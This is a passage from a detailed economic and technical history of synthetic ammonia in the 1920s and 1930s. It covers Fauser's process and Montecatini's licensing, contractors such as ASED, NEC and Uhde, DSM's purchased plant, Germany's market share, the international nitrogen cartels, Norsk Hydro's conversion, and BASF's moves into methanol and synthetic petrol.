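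Du Pont had meanwhile decided to triple production at Belle. By September 1929 the works could make more than 220 tons a day. Travis attributes Belle's success to Casale's process and calls Claude's a failure. Former employees agree that Casale's converters accounted for most of the early growth. But around 1930 Belle could make 125 tons a day by Claude's process and only 100 by Casale's, so Du Pont must have solved many of the earlier problems. The company gradually combined features of the two into a process of its own.

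Du Pont also gained access to British experience. ICI, Brunner Mond's successor, agreed at the end of the 1920s to exchange know-how with Du Pont, and in November 1928 it broke off ties with Allied, its old source of American information. Du Pont's engineers then inspected Billingham. They could apply little of what they saw to their own high-pressure converters, but Billingham's way of making hydrogen from coke was probably of more interest.

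Sparre had hoped in 1923 that very high pressure would make Allied's process obsolete, but it did not. In the mid-1930s Allied made about 60 per cent of American synthetic ammonia, working below 300 atmospheres with a process that its chemists had improved using samples from Oppau. Du Pont made the other 40 per cent, and the two companies cooperated to control the fertilizer market.

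## Fauser and the plant contractors: buying a complete factory after 1926

After 1926 a company could start making synthetic ammonia without laboratories or lawyers like Du Pont's. Engineering contractors, which designed and equipped plants for other companies, would deliver most of a factory to a coal mine or coke works that had never handled gas at 200 atmospheres. Casale had supplied converters with his licences since 1921, but the contractors of the late 1920s often supplied the fertilizer plant as well. They sold three processes that had played little part in the trade until then, including an Italian one developed by the engineer Giacomo Fauser.

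### From welding gas to ammonia

Fauser's father owned a foundry in Novara, west of Milan, that needed oxygen for welding and had to pay for electricity even when it stood idle. Fauser used the unused electricity to split water, and by 1913 he had an electrolytic cell that worked well enough for many Italian workshops to install it during the war. According to Perugini's *Grande impresa e Italia autarchica. La Montecatini 1929-1943*, a history of the company that later backed Fauser, he burned the leftover hydrogen as fuel until he began looking for a better use.

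Fauser went to BASF first. At a meeting in Ludwigshafen he told Haber and Bosch about his cell, and about a burner that used a hydrogen flame to remove the oxygen from air. He asked to use their patents, and they refused. Perugini draws on Fauser's memoir and the books of a long-time colleague, so the account may be embellished. If it is broadly right, BASF's refusal led Fauser to develop his own process and become a competitor, whereas Claude and Casale had begun their work during the war.

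Fauser's pilot plant of 1920 made 4 kilograms of ammonia an hour. He built it around a 320-millimetre howitzer from his father's works. Perugini calls the gun a compressor, but it more likely served as the converter, as gun barrels did for Casale in Italy and Ishizaka in Japan. The gun could withstand no more than 200 to 250 atmospheres, so Fauser had to work at BASF's pressure while his competitors used 800 or 1,000.

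Fauser made up for the low pressure by controlling the temperature. When 17 per cent of the gas reacts, the heat released warms the whole stream by about 130 °C. In a single bed of catalyst, gas that entered at 450 °C would leave at about 580 °C, where the equilibrium allows little ammonia. He divided the catalyst into four layers and cooled the gas in tubes between them so that it could keep reacting.

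Perugini gives Fauser's yield as 17 per cent at 200 atmospheres and 550 °C. This must be the share of the gas that reacts, because the mixture can contain at most 11.9 per cent ammonia under those conditions, according to Claude's table. That maximum corresponds to 21 per cent of the gas having reacted, so Fauser got about four-fifths of what was possible. Perugini gives 10 per cent for the Haber-Bosch process at the same pressure.

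Fauser's catalyst was iron oxide with alumina, much like his competitors', but he added potassium chloride where they used potassium oxide. Perugini thinks he probably did this to set himself apart from them. The rest of the plant was conventional. Fauser obtained nitrogen by burning some of the hydrogen in air, washed the ammonia out of the gas with a spray of water, and returned the unreacted gas to the converter.

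### Merano and the price of electricity

Montecatini, a mining company that dominated Italy's phosphate fertilizer trade, took up the process in the early 1920s. Its head, Guido Donegani, told shareholders in March 1922 that semi-industrial production was starting at Novara. This probably explains why *Giacomo Fauser (1892-1971)* (Nebbia, 2010) dates the first plant to 1922, while Perugini dates it to 1924, when Novara had a capacity of about 12 tonnes of ammonia a day.

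Montecatini then built wherever it could get hydropower. Perugini gives these capacities, in thousands of tonnes of nitrogen a year:

| Works | Start | Initial | 1930 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | 1924 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Mas | 1924 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merano | 1925 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Crotone | 1927 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Other companies' works | 1923–33 | – | 15.3 | 38 |
| Italy | | – | 54.3 | 90.5 |

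At Merano, in the Alps, the electrolytic cells stood beside the power station at Marlengo, and underground pipes carried the hydrogen several kilometres to the synthesis plant. Merano may well have been the largest ammonia plant outside Germany by 1925, as Rouwenhorst and colleagues say, since Billingham was making about 31 tonnes a day in March of that year. But their figure for Merano's output, about 108 tonnes a day, looks too high for that date. The capacities Perugini gives work out to about 49 tonnes a day initially and only 84 in 1933.

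Electricity limited how far Montecatini could grow. A dispute over the price of power delayed the Crotone works by more than a year. At Coghinas, in Sardinia, the power came so late that Montecatini sold its plant to the local electricity company. Fauser kept improving the electrolytic cells and the synthesis, and Perugini reports that consumption fell from 17–20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of ammonia at Novara in 1924 to just over 12 at Merano in 1930. The Merano figure is probably too low, or leaves something out, because a cost study from the same year, which Perugini also reproduces, implies 13.2 kilowatt-hours for the hydrogen alone and 14.4 in total.

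That study came from two engineers at the Banca Commerciale, which financed Montecatini. They found that Merano made ammonium sulphate for 24 per cent less than Nera Montoro, where the Terni company used Casale's process. Terni's managing director claimed a 20 to 40 per cent advantage for his own company. Perugini accepts the engineers' view. Their figures are more detailed than the managing director's, but about half the difference in the cost of ammonia came from cheaper hydrogen, so they are weaker evidence about the two ammonia processes than they seem.

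### Why Montecatini began to sell

Until 1926 Montecatini turned down many foreign requests for Fauser's patents. Donegani told shareholders in 1929 that the policy had changed because he had become convinced that refusals would not stop new plants abroad, since the builders would use similar patents. Casale and Claude were already selling their processes, so refusing only cost Montecatini licence income.

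Montecatini also had less to lose from licensing than BASF, whose works depended partly on exports. It sold most of its fertilizer in Italy, and its dependence on electrolysis made it a weak competitor elsewhere. As Perugini argues, it made sense for Montecatini to export technology instead of fertilizer. It still refused to license the process in Italy, where a licensee would have competed with it directly.

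In 1926 it founded a joint company in Brussels with Evence Coppée, a Belgian group that owned and built coke ovens. The new company, Ammoniaque Synthétique et Dérivés (ASED), sold Fauser's process around the world and ran its own plant at Willebroek, in Belgium, which took its hydrogen from coke-oven gas. The bank's engineers calculated that a plant of the Willebroek type could make ammonium sulphate for 13 per cent less than Merano.

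Coke makers turned out to be the contractors' best customers. They had gas to spare, and many already sold ammonium sulphate as a by-product. Claude and the German company Linde had both developed ways to extract the hydrogen. Figures from the US Tariff Commission, which Perugini reproduces, show how quickly the hydrogen supply changed:

| Source of hydrogen for the world's synthetic ammonia | 1927 | 1930 | 1934 |
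|---|---|---|---|
| Water gas | 89.0% | 69.7% | 57.0% |
| Coke-oven gas | 3.0% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Electrolysis | 6.4% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| Other | 1.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

World output of synthetic ammonia nearly doubled between 1927 and 1934, and coke-oven gas accounted for almost half of the increase. In the table, the commission's figure for electrolysis in 1930 is half the 30 per cent that Rouwenhorst and colleagues give. The commission's figure is more trustworthy because it belongs to a yearly series that covers every source.

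Along with the ammonia process, ASED sold processes for turning ammonia into fertilizer, which coke works needed because farmers could not spread ammonia itself. Fauser had developed processes for nitric acid and several nitrates. He had also found a cheaper way to make ammonium sulphate, by spraying sulphuric acid into a chamber of ammonia gas. This produced a dry powder and eliminated the costly centrifuges that other plants needed. Even Grande Paroisse, which owned Claude's process, bought Fauser's patents for ammonium nitrate in 1931–32.

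### An American contractor and a German one

Two American chemists, Louis Jones and Charles Brown, founded the Nitrogen Engineering Corporation (NEC) in the early 1920s. Both had worked on nitric acid during the war. Perugini describes their process as essentially an imitation of Haber-Bosch. American Cyanamid, a large carbide and cyanamide producer, later absorbed the firm and in 1928 set up a Swiss company, Hydro Nitro, to sell the process in Europe. NEC did almost all its business abroad. By 1933 its plants had a combined capacity of 381,500 tonnes a year, of which only 3,500 were in the United States.

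The German engineer Friedrich Uhde lowered the pressure, whereas Claude and Casale had raised it. His process, named after its first user, the Mont Cenis coal mine at Herne-Sodingen in the Ruhr, ran at about 100 atmospheres and 400 to 425 °C. This could work because the lower temperature more than offset the effect of the lower pressure on the equilibrium. The calculated maximum ammonia content of the gas is 24 per cent at 100 atmospheres and 400 °C, compared with 17 per cent at 200 atmospheres and 500 °C. As late as 1928, Ernst knew of no commercial plant that ran at such a low temperature.

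Uhde needed a catalyst that was active at 400 °C. He prepared it from a complex cyanide of iron, while the other inventors started from iron oxide. The low pressure saved steel and compression but required the plant to refrigerate the gas to condense the ammonia. In 1926 Uhde and several German companies founded the Gasverarbeitungsgesellschaft ("gas-processing company") to sell the process.

The table compares the three processes, using Perugini's figures for pressure, temperature and yield.

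| | Fauser | NEC | Mont Cenis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (atmospheres) | 200–250 | 200–350 | 100 |
| Temperature | 550 °C | 500–600 °C | 400–425 °C |
| Catalyst | Iron oxide, alumina, potassium chloride | Iron with promoters | Iron from a complex cyanide |
| Yield per pass | 17% | 16% | 15% |

In Japan, Montecatini offered its licence for ¥8 per ton of yearly sulphate capacity, while Sumitomo paid NEC ¥11. The ¥3 difference seems too small to justify Perugini's description of Montecatini's pricing as outright dumping. The cost of the plant mattered far more. Dai-Nihon Jinzo's Fauser works cost ¥150 per ton of capacity to build and equip, compared with ¥195 for Sumitomo's NEC works.

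The contractors also found customers in Germany. The first Mont Cenis plant started up in 1928 with four converters, each with a capacity of 25 tonnes a day. By the end of the decade, eight German companies other than I.G. Farben had built ammonia plants. Three chose the Mont Cenis process, two chose NEC's, and one each chose Claude's, Casale's and Fauser's. I.G. Farben had lost its technical monopoly even at home, although it still owned 81 per cent of German capacity in 1933.

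### What a coal company could buy

Contractors usually supplied the design and the main equipment, sent engineers to start the plant, and trained some of the buyer's staff. A good contract also guaranteed the plant's output and its consumption of gas and power, guarantees that Patart's company could not give at Toulouse. The buyer still had a lot to do, as the example of Dutch State Mines (later DSM) shows.

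The Dutch state had founded DSM in 1902 to mine coal in Limburg, in the south-east of the country. The company was used to buying plants, as van Rooij recounts in *The company that changed itself*. A German contractor built its first coke ovens, and Coppée built the second set. By the mid-1920s DSM had more coke-oven gas than it could easily sell, because nearby towns preferred to run their own gasworks. Frits van Iterson, a member of the managing board and former professor of mechanical engineering, wanted to make as much money as possible from every by-product.

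DSM's plan for a large fertilizer works took shape at the end of 1925. The company never considered developing its own ammonia process, since it lacked the ability and several contractors were offering theirs. It chose ASED, whose Belgian parent it already knew. From 1928 ASED built the ammonia plant and another for ammonium sulphate, while DSM put up the buildings, laid out the site and supervised ASED. DSM's large technical department already did such work for its mines.

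DSM did not have anyone who understood the process. In 1929 the company hired a chemist, Gé Berkhoff, for the section that separated hydrogen and nitrogen at very low temperatures. Van Iterson had wanted a physicist but could not find one. DSM sent Berkhoff to the low-temperature laboratory at Leiden University and then to Willebroek, where he could watch plants like the one ASED was building in Limburg. He then coached three chemical engineers whom DSM had hired from a synthetic-fibre company.

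DSM shipped its first ammonium sulphate in May 1930, and van Rooij reports that the ammonia plant was soon running fairly smoothly. It could initially make about 25,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, or 87 tonnes of ammonia a day, close to the 100 tonnes a day that Brunner Mond had planned for Billingham. DSM took less than two and a half years from the start of construction to its first sales, whereas Brunner Mond, which bought its site in April 1920, was still making less than a third of its planned output in March 1925.

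The contractor was only partly responsible for that difference. Engineers knew much more about compressors and steel in 1928 than in 1920, and DSM had spent two years on its plans before construction began. A comparison with Toulouse better shows the value of buying a plant that had already worked as a whole. The French state factory there combined equipment from several suppliers and had years of breakdowns, while ASED had comparable plants running at Willebroek.

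Contractors could not guarantee a market for the fertilizer. DSM had calculated its likely profits but, according to van Rooij, simply assumed there was a market. Many other coke makers had ordered ammonia plants too, and in the resulting glut the Dutch price of ammonium sulphate fell from 10.17 guilders per 100 kilograms in 1929–30 to 4.55 three years later. DSM's fertilizer works still avoided a loss. Buying from ASED had not tied the company to a single supplier, and in August 1931 it hired Uhde to build plants for nitric acid and another fertilizer, calcium ammonium nitrate.

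DSM took much longer to learn to improve the process than to run it. In 1928 its managers already thought research essential for a large company, but they put off founding a laboratory until the fertilizer works was finished. Berkhoff and a colleague raised the matter again in 1935, the board approved a central laboratory in 1938, and the researchers moved in late in 1940. After the war DSM set up its own engineering department and a subsidiary, Stamicarbon, that sold licences.

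### State buyers and a Canadian smelter

Montecatini soon competed with its Dutch customer, DSM. In 1929 it and Coppée founded a company to build an even larger plant at Sluiskil, near the Belgian border, mainly for export. The Dutch government at first welcomed the project. But Sluiskil would produce more cheaply than DSM, and when the market weakened, the government withdrew the company's permission to buy cheap electricity from Belgium. It also let Dutch sulphuric acid producers agree on a large price increase. The company had to add its own power station and acid plant, and the cost rose from 260 million to 500 million Belgian francs. The plant opened in November 1930.

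Governments elsewhere in Europe were buying plants too. The table gives Perugini's capacities for 1933, except for Dugi Rat, whose figure is based on the 11 tonnes a day that Rouwenhorst and colleagues report.

| Plant | Process | Hydrogen | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutterade, Netherlands (DSM) | Fauser | Coke-oven gas | 50,000 |
| Sluiskil, Netherlands (private) | Fauser | Coke-oven gas | 62,000 |
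| Tarnów, Poland (state) | Fauser | Coke-oven gas | 30,000 |
| Gorlovka, Soviet Union (state) | Fauser | Water gas | 30,000 |
| Three other Soviet plants (state) | NEC and Casale | – | 158,000 |
| Dugi Rat, Yugoslavia (state) | Casale | Electrolysis | 3,900 |
| Trail, Canada (private) | Fauser | Electrolysis | 15,000 |

One of Perugini's tables lists the Fauser plants outside Italy in tonnes of ammonia, and another gives them by country in tonnes of nitrogen, yet both total 299,000. Ammonia is probably the right unit for these plants, because Sluiskil's 62,000 tonnes of ammonia would contain 51,000 tonnes of nitrogen, which agrees with a separate estimate for that plant. The figure for the other Soviet plants comes from the nitrogen table, so it may also be in tonnes of ammonia.

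The Soviet Union bought from three foreign suppliers. NEC's plants there had a capacity of 140,000 tonnes a year, three-quarters of the Soviet total and more than a third of the capacity NEC had sold worldwide. Casale's process accounted for another 18,000 tonnes. In Poland the state factory at Tarnów was the largest Fauser plant, and four smaller plants used the Fauser, NEC and Claude processes. For Yugoslavia, Perugini lists one Casale plant of 27,000 tonnes, seven times the capacity of Dugi Rat. If they are the same plant, a misplaced decimal point would explain most of the gap.

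These purchases give some support to Caro's complaint, reported in *Non-BASF Ammonia Technologies*, that most of the new factories were built out of political rather than economic necessity. But state ownership alone does not prove him right. The Dutch government had told DSM's managers in 1913 to run the company like a private business, and they went into fertilizer because they had gas to sell.

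The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company built an ammonia plant at Trail, British Columbia, in 1930 without state backing, near a hydroelectric station on the Kootenay River. The company used Fauser's process but bought electrolytic cells from three makers, including Fauser. Rouwenhorst and colleagues give the plant's capacity as 38,000 tonnes a year, while Perugini's table gives 15,000. The lower figure is the better guide to what the company first bought, because it comes from Montecatini's own list of the plants it had equipped. The plant later grew to about 200 tonnes a day, and the company replaced all three makers' cells with its own.

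## Germany's position from 1919 to 1934: lost monopoly, large market share

By Ernst's count, 51 synthetic ammonia plants were running or under construction worldwide in 1927, up from one in 1913. He lists only three in Germany: Oppau, Leuna and an unfinished plant at Piesteritz. Germany had lost its technical monopoly years earlier, but Oppau and Leuna still made about three-quarters of the world's synthetic ammonia in the year to June 1927.

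### World output in tonnes of nitrogen

The tables below give Ernst's figures in thousands of tonnes of nitrogen, converted from short tons. The first table shows how much nitrogen each process could take from the air in a year.

| Capacity | End of 1913 | End of 1918 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric arc | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Cyanamide | 60 | 318 | 286 |
| Synthetic ammonia | 6 | 299 | 888 |

The 1918 figures include unfinished plants, and the 1927 figure for synthetic ammonia includes 232,000 tonnes of capacity under construction. Cyanamide was still slightly ahead at the end of the war because so many countries had built cyanamide plants for munitions. The owners later closed or dismantled some of these plants.

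Synthetic ammonia also competed with Chilean nitrate and with by-product ammonia from coke ovens and gasworks. The next table shows world output from all these sources. The last row comes from the Southland Times (1929), a New Zealand newspaper.

| Year to mid- | Chilean nitrate | By-product ammonia | Nitrogen from the air | of which synthetic ammonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 382 | 274 | 449 | – | 1,105 |
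| 1926 | 322 | 299 | 582 | 376 | 1,203 |
| 1927 | 270 | 309 | 732 | 538 | 1,312 |
| 1928 | 390 | 392 | 876 | – | 1,657 |

By country, Ernst's figures for by-product ammonia and nitrogen from the air combined are:

| Output | 1913 | 1920 | 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 124 | 190 | 406 |
| Britain | 91 | 86 | 101 |
| United States | 36 | 93 | 124 |
| France | 17 | 13 | 43 |
| Italy | 5 | 6 | 20 |

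Germany's nitrogen output more than doubled between 1920 and 1925, when Claude, Casale and Brunner Mond all began production. By 1925 Germany was making more than the other four countries combined. All the growth since 1913 came from nitrogen fixed from the air, which rose from 10,000 tonnes in 1913 to 339,000 in 1925. Output of by-product ammonia fell by about two-fifths over the same period.

Germany's share depends heavily on what one counts. In 1926–27 it made 74 per cent of the world's synthetic ammonia. With its cyanamide and by-product ammonia, it made about 530,000 tonnes of nitrogen, or 40 per cent of the world's supply from all sources. (This assumes that by-product output had not changed since 1925.)

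The Evening Post (1929), another New Zealand newspaper, reported that Germany would make 550,000 tons in 1929, about half the world's output. That share must refer to nitrogen fixed from the air, because 550,000 tons was a third of the total from all sources in 1927–28.

Germany was still the largest producer in 1934, ahead of the United States and Japan, according to Rouwenhorst and colleagues. US Tariff Commission figures show that world output of synthetic ammonia had nearly doubled since 1927, to roughly a million tonnes of nitrogen. Hydro's *1930 cooperation and market shares during the depression*, a company history, puts I.G. Farben's output at the start of the 1930s at more than five times Norsk Hydro's, which would be over 415,000 tonnes. If I.G. Farben was still making that much in 1934, it had about 40 per cent of the world's synthetic ammonia. The estimate is rough, but a fall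 from 74 per cent to about 40 is plausible, because all the other countries had been building and almost none of the capacity under construction in 1927 was German.

### Why Leuna was hard to undercut

Leuna made 286,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1926–27. Ernst considered Billingham Germany's closest competitor, "if indeed she can be considered as having competition", and its capacity was 20,000 tonnes. As a rule, the cost of coal-based hydrogen equipment rises with the 0.6th power of capacity, so a plant 14 times as large should cost about a third as much per tonne of output (14 to the power of −0.4). Leuna's real advantage was probably smaller, because BASF had enlarged the works partly by adding units of the same kind.

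BASF also had a cheap way to turn ammonia into fertilizer. The usual method took about a ton of sulphuric acid for every ton of ammonium sulphate, and Germany had no large source of the acid. It did have gypsum, a common mineral made of calcium sulphate. BASF ground the gypsum to a fine powder, suspended it in water and treated it with ammonia and carbon dioxide for six to nine hours:

CaSO₄ + 2NH₃ + CO₂ + H₂O → CaCO₃ + (NH₄)₂SO₄

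The carbon dioxide cost almost nothing because it was a waste gas from the hydrogen plant. In 1923 Leuna used 2,300 tons of gypsum a day from the company's own mines in the Harz mountains to make 2,000 tons of sulphate. Workers ran the leftover chalk onto the ground, where it formed lakes of sludge. Billingham used the same method, so it gave Leuna no advantage over the British. Works that made their hydrogen by electrolysis had no such waste gas and normally had to buy acid.

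The German works also benefited from their age. *Cartels as a Form of Concentration in Industry*, a study of the dye industry, notes that established producers had an advantage because they had already written off much of the cost of their factories, and that this mattered in nitrogen as well. A new producer needed a price that covered interest and repayment on its plant, while I.G. Farben could keep selling at a price that covered little more than coal, wages and repairs.

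Finally, I.G. Farben had a large market at home. Strotmann, in *Nitrogenous Fertilisers in Germany*, follows that market's move from Chilean nitrate to domestic ammonia and cyanamide between 1914 and 1930. According to Ernst's trade figures, German imports of Chilean nitrate fell from 121,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1913 to about 4,000 in 1925, although farms and industry were using over 40 per cent more nitrogen. Germany now consumed more nitrogen than the United States and exported less than a fifth of its output. British producers depended far more on exports. In 1929 they exported 587,476 of their 828,832 tons of ammonium sulphate, or 71 per cent, according to Hansard (1930).

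### Why BASF stayed in a cartel

From 1919 the German producers sold their nitrogen through a syndicate, which, according to a Nuremberg trial record at the Mazal Library, set production quotas and handled sales within Germany. Riani, in *Cartel versus Monopoly*, describes it as a cartel of several small producers and one very large one, BASF. She argues that BASF could have become a monopolist, but that the cartel set prices well below the monopoly level until the end of the Second World War, and she asks why BASF stayed in it.

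Part of the answer may lie in how one calculates a monopoly price. If a price rise of 1 per cent cuts sales by e per cent, and each extra ton costs c to make, the most profitable price p is

p = c × e / (e − 1)

Khosla estimated the price elasticity of demand, e, at about 1.5 for ammonium sulphate in Japan. German farmers may have responded differently, but at that value a monopolist would charge three times its cost, which would have attracted competitors. If customers can switch to another supplier, e is larger for the seller than for the market as a whole. At e = 4, the most profitable price is only a third above cost.

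From about 1926 the main threat was new plants. Any German coal company with spare coke-oven gas could buy an ammonia plant from a contractor, and by the end of the decade eight companies outside I.G. Farben had done so. The cartel's prices were moderate, and higher ones would have drawn in more companies.

This explanation does not fit the early 1920s, when hardly anyone could have bought a plant. The government was probably the stronger restraint on prices then. It had helped pay for the wartime works and wanted cheap food for a country that had recently gone hungry. Moderate prices also suited BASF, because a works as large as Leuna produces most cheaply at full capacity.

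BASF would also have gained little by trying to drive out the small producers, because coke ovens would have kept producing ammonia whatever its price. In 1925 German by-product ammonia contained 66,000 tonnes of nitrogen, about a sixth of the country's output. A quota kept that ammonia from being dumped on the market, and BASF gave up fairly few sales in return.

### More plants than customers

Ernst's own list of plants gave reason to doubt his 1928 claim that there was room for every producer. He wrote that world demand was growing by about 91,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, but the capacity under construction in 1927 was equal to two and a half years of that growth. That figure excluded a further 68,000 tonnes planned for Billingham and the conversion of Norsk Hydro's arc plants, which could quadruple their output. The world's ammonia plants were already running at only about 82 per cent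 of capacity.

Output then grew far faster than Ernst had forecast demand would grow. The Southland Times reported an increase of 34 per cent in one year, to 1,657,300 tons in 1927–28. The increase was 26 per cent when measured against Ernst's total for the year before. By that measure, Chile accounted for about a third of the extra nitrogen, so the new ammonia plants were not the only cause of the glut.

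Prices were falling well before the Depression. In 1925 ammonium sulphate sold in Britain for 14 guineas a ton, or about 175 guilders a tonne. The Dutch price was 102 guilders in 1929–30 and 46 three years later. British and Dutch prices are not strictly comparable, but on these figures they fell by more than 40 per cent before 1930 and then by more than half during the Depression.

The slump in farm prices made the glut much worse. A farmer buys fertilizer only if the extra crop will sell for more than the fertilizer costs, so nitrogen sales fell when grain became cheap. Producers who had borrowed to build plants for a growing market now left much of that capacity idle.

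Chile suffered most. Ernst reproduces the costs of one of its better nitrate works, which spent $37.57 on each long ton loaded on a ship, including $12.30, nearly a third, in export duty. Freight brought the total to about $45, or $280 per tonne of nitrogen. The same amount of nitrogen in ammonia cost about $161 at 6 cents a pound, which Ernst considered a high price. Removing the duty would have deprived the Chilean government of a major source of income and still left Chilean nitrogen at about $204 per tonne. The comparison slightly favors ammonia, because a factory still had to turn it into fertilizer, whereas farmers could spread nitrate as it was.

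For a time the growing market hid this weakness. Chile's nitrate production fell to 1.6 million tonnes in 1927, rose to 3.2 million in 1929, more than before the war, and was below half a million by 1933. Time's *Science v. Nature* reported that European competition had destroyed Chile's "semimonopoly" so completely that its producers were glad to sign a price-fixing agreement.

### Quotas, territories and prices

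The first broad agreement came in the summer of 1929, before the crash, when the German, British and Chilean producers agreed on prices. The new, lower prices took effect on 1 July. The Evening Post expected Norsk Hydro to join the agreement. It quoted a Berlin newspaper's view that the three countries would now dominate the world market and that the lower prices would save German farmers a lot of money. Cartels do not usually begin by cutting prices. The most likely reason for the cut is that the members wanted to discourage the many companies then considering new plants.

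I.G. Farben, ICI and Norsk Hydro then formed a closer alliance, known as the DEN group after the German names for Germany, England and Norway. I.G. Farben wanted the alliance because it had the most capacity to fill, ICI because it had just finished a very large extension, and Norsk Hydro because it sold only 5 per cent of its output in Norway.

In August 1930 the DEN group, Chile and most of the other European producers set up an international nitrogen convention. According to Khosla, it divided the world's markets among the major exporters. It lapsed after a year because the members could not agree on how to renew it, and the European producers formed a new one in 1932.

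| Agreement | Members | What it fixed | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nitrogen syndicate | German producers | Quotas, prices and sales in Germany | 1919 to 1945 |
| Price agreement of 1929 | Germany, Britain, Chile | Export prices | About a year, until the wider convention |
| DEN group | I.G. Farben, ICI, Norsk Hydro | A common position on sales and quotas | Through the 1930s |
| First international convention | DEN group, Chile, most of Europe | Markets and quotas | 1930 to 1931 |
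| Second convention | European producers, later Chile | Markets and quotas | 1932 to 1939, with changes |
| Agreements with Japan | Exporters and Japanese producers | Terms of trade with Japan | The first lasted about a year |

French producers left the international cartel very early and relied on state protection, according to Llopart. France had less to gain from a share of export markets than Germany or Britain did. In 1925 it imported nearly twice as much nitrogen as it made, so its new factories could find customers by replacing imports. They needed the government to keep foreign fertilizer out, and the government had its own reason to do so because it owned the works at Toulouse.

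Japanese producers negotiated with the exporters directly. The Noguchi–Bosch agreement of 1931 replaced the Fujiyama–Bosch agreement of 1930, and Khosla describes it as a renegotiation. In 1932 Japan's main producers formed a joint sales agency to hold up prices and control output. Only the makers of by-product sulphate stayed outside. Khosla credits these cartels with keeping Japanese prices fairly stable as new factories opened. His averages suggest that the stability came late. Between 1929 and 1933 Japanese output grew by 18 per cent a year in volume but only 6 per cent in value, so prices must have fallen by about 10 per cent a year.

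The European agreements did not stop the fall in prices either. The Dutch price was at its lowest two years after the first convention. Dividing up the existing customers could not make farmers buy more, and cartel members with idle plants had good reason to ask for a larger quota.

### Norsk Hydro and the turn to licensing

I.G. Farben began to license the Haber-Bosch process more freely when customers no longer needed it. Norsk Hydro is the clearest example. Its arc furnaces used so much electricity that by 1926 the company had to replace them or give up. That August, its board approved an ammonia plant at Notodden using the process of the American contractor NEC, which Hydro describes as equal to the German one. The plant started up on 9 February 1928 and proved very efficient.

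By then Hydro had also reached an agreement with I.G. Farben. Axel Aubert, who became managing director in 1927, chose the German process for the much larger works at Rjukan. According to Hydro's account, the managers worried more about sales than technology because they could see cartels forming. Unlike the American contractor, which could only sell them a plant, I.G. Farben could offer them a secure place in the market.

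I.G. Farben had good reasons to license Norsk Hydro. Ernst calculated that the electricity with which Norsk Hydro fixed 32,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year could fix 127,000 tonnes as ammonia. If I.G. Farben had refused, Norsk Hydro could have built the whole plant with NEC and competed with Leuna. The licence instead made I.G. Farben a part-owner of Norsk Hydro, with a large say in where its fertilizer went. Norsk Hydro also renamed its best-known product, Norwegian saltpetre, as "Badische" calcium nitrate, after BASF.

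More than 6,000 people worked on the conversion. It included new factories at Herøya on the coast and a change from alternating to direct current at the power stations. On 19 October 1929, days before the New York stock market crashed, the company celebrated at Rjukan with sausages and beer in a disused factory.

Norsk Hydro could pay for the new plant only by running it at full output, so Aubert negotiated again. I.G. Farben guaranteed sales of at least 83,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, nearly three times what Norsk Hydro had made in the mid-1920s. That was close to the new plant's full capacity. Rouwenhorst and colleagues give Rjukan's capacity as 295 tonnes of ammonia a day, or about 85,000 tonnes of nitrogen in a working year of 350 days.

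In a shrinking market, such a guarantee meant that I.G. Farben had to make more of the cuts at its own works, a large concession to keep a competitor inside the cartel. The arrangement did not fully protect Norsk Hydro, which made a loss in 1933–34, but the company was paying dividends again by the end of the decade.

I.G. Farben could not have got terms like these from most of its later customers. The French state was already entitled to the process when it ordered German converters for Toulouse in 1928. Companies in Japan had half a dozen alternatives by the time I.G. Farben began to look for licensees there.

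### Methanol and petrol

The company also used its experience with high pressure to make other products. In 1923 BASF began to make methanol, an alcohol used as a solvent and a chemical raw material, at Leuna:

CO + 2H₂ ⇌ CH₃OH

Methanol synthesis closely resembles ammonia synthesis. It turns three volumes of gas into one and gives off heat, so it too works best at high pressure and needs a catalyst, a cooled converter and a recycle loop. The main ingredients were the hydrogen and carbon monoxide in water gas, so BASF could now use the carbon monoxide it had worked hard to remove in its ammonia plants. The catalyst was a mixture of zinc and chromium oxides. Until then, manufacturers had made methanol by heating wood, which was far more expensive.

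BASF led in methanol only briefly. Patart had patented a synthesis in France in 1921, and anyone who could run an ammonia plant already had most of the skills and equipment needed to make methanol. Commercial Solvents ran a new ammonia unit at Peoria, Illinois, for a few weeks, then made a few changes and used it to produce 4,000 gallons of methanol a day. Ernst points out that the company could switch back whenever ammonia paid better.

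Making petrol from coal was much harder. The German chemist Friedrich Bergius had shown before the war that hydrogen at high pressure can turn coal into oil. Petrol contains about two hydrogen atoms for every carbon atom and brown coal only about one, so the process needs a great deal of hydrogen. BASF expected oil to become scarce and expensive, so it took over Bergius's patents in the mid-1920s, developed catalysts that could withstand the sulphur in coal, and started up a plant at Leuna in April 1927.

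New oilfields and the Depression made imported petrol far cheaper than Leuna's synthetic petrol. I.G. Farben kept the plant running at a loss, partly because it shared compressors, gas generators and staff with an ammonia works that was running below capacity. In December 1933 Hitler's government, which wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off, guaranteed the company a price that covered its costs and a buyer for up to 350,000 tonnes a year.

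## How long the lead lasted and why

Germany's lead in ammonia synthesis lasted less than three years, nearly eight years or about two decades, depending on the starting date and what counts as catching up. A small plant at Syracuse, New York, ended the technical monopoly in August 1921. German works probably went on making most of the world's synthetic ammonia until at least 1930.

### Eight cases compared

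In the table, a large plant is one that could make about 50 tonnes of ammonia a day, two and a half times Oppau's opening rate.

| Case | Route | First industrial output | First large plant | Main source of hydrogen | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, France | Invention | 1922 | About 1930 | Coke-oven gas | Little |
| Casale, Italy | Invention | 1922 | 1926, in Japan | Electrolysis | Military orders for his first employer |
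| Fauser, Italy | Invention | 1924 | 1925 | Electrolysis | Little |
| Brunner Mond, Britain | Copying | December 1923 | By 1927 | Water gas | Site, report on Oppau, credit guarantee |
| Toulouse, France | Licence, used late | April 1927 | 1931 | Water gas | Owner |
| Japan | Purchase, later public research | October 1923 | 1926 | Electrolysis | Research laboratory, support in Korea |
| United States | Company and public research, later purchase | August 1921 | 1928 | Water gas | Wartime plant, laboratory, seized patents |
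| DSM, Netherlands | Purchase of a complete plant | 1930 | 1930 | Coke-oven gas | Owner |

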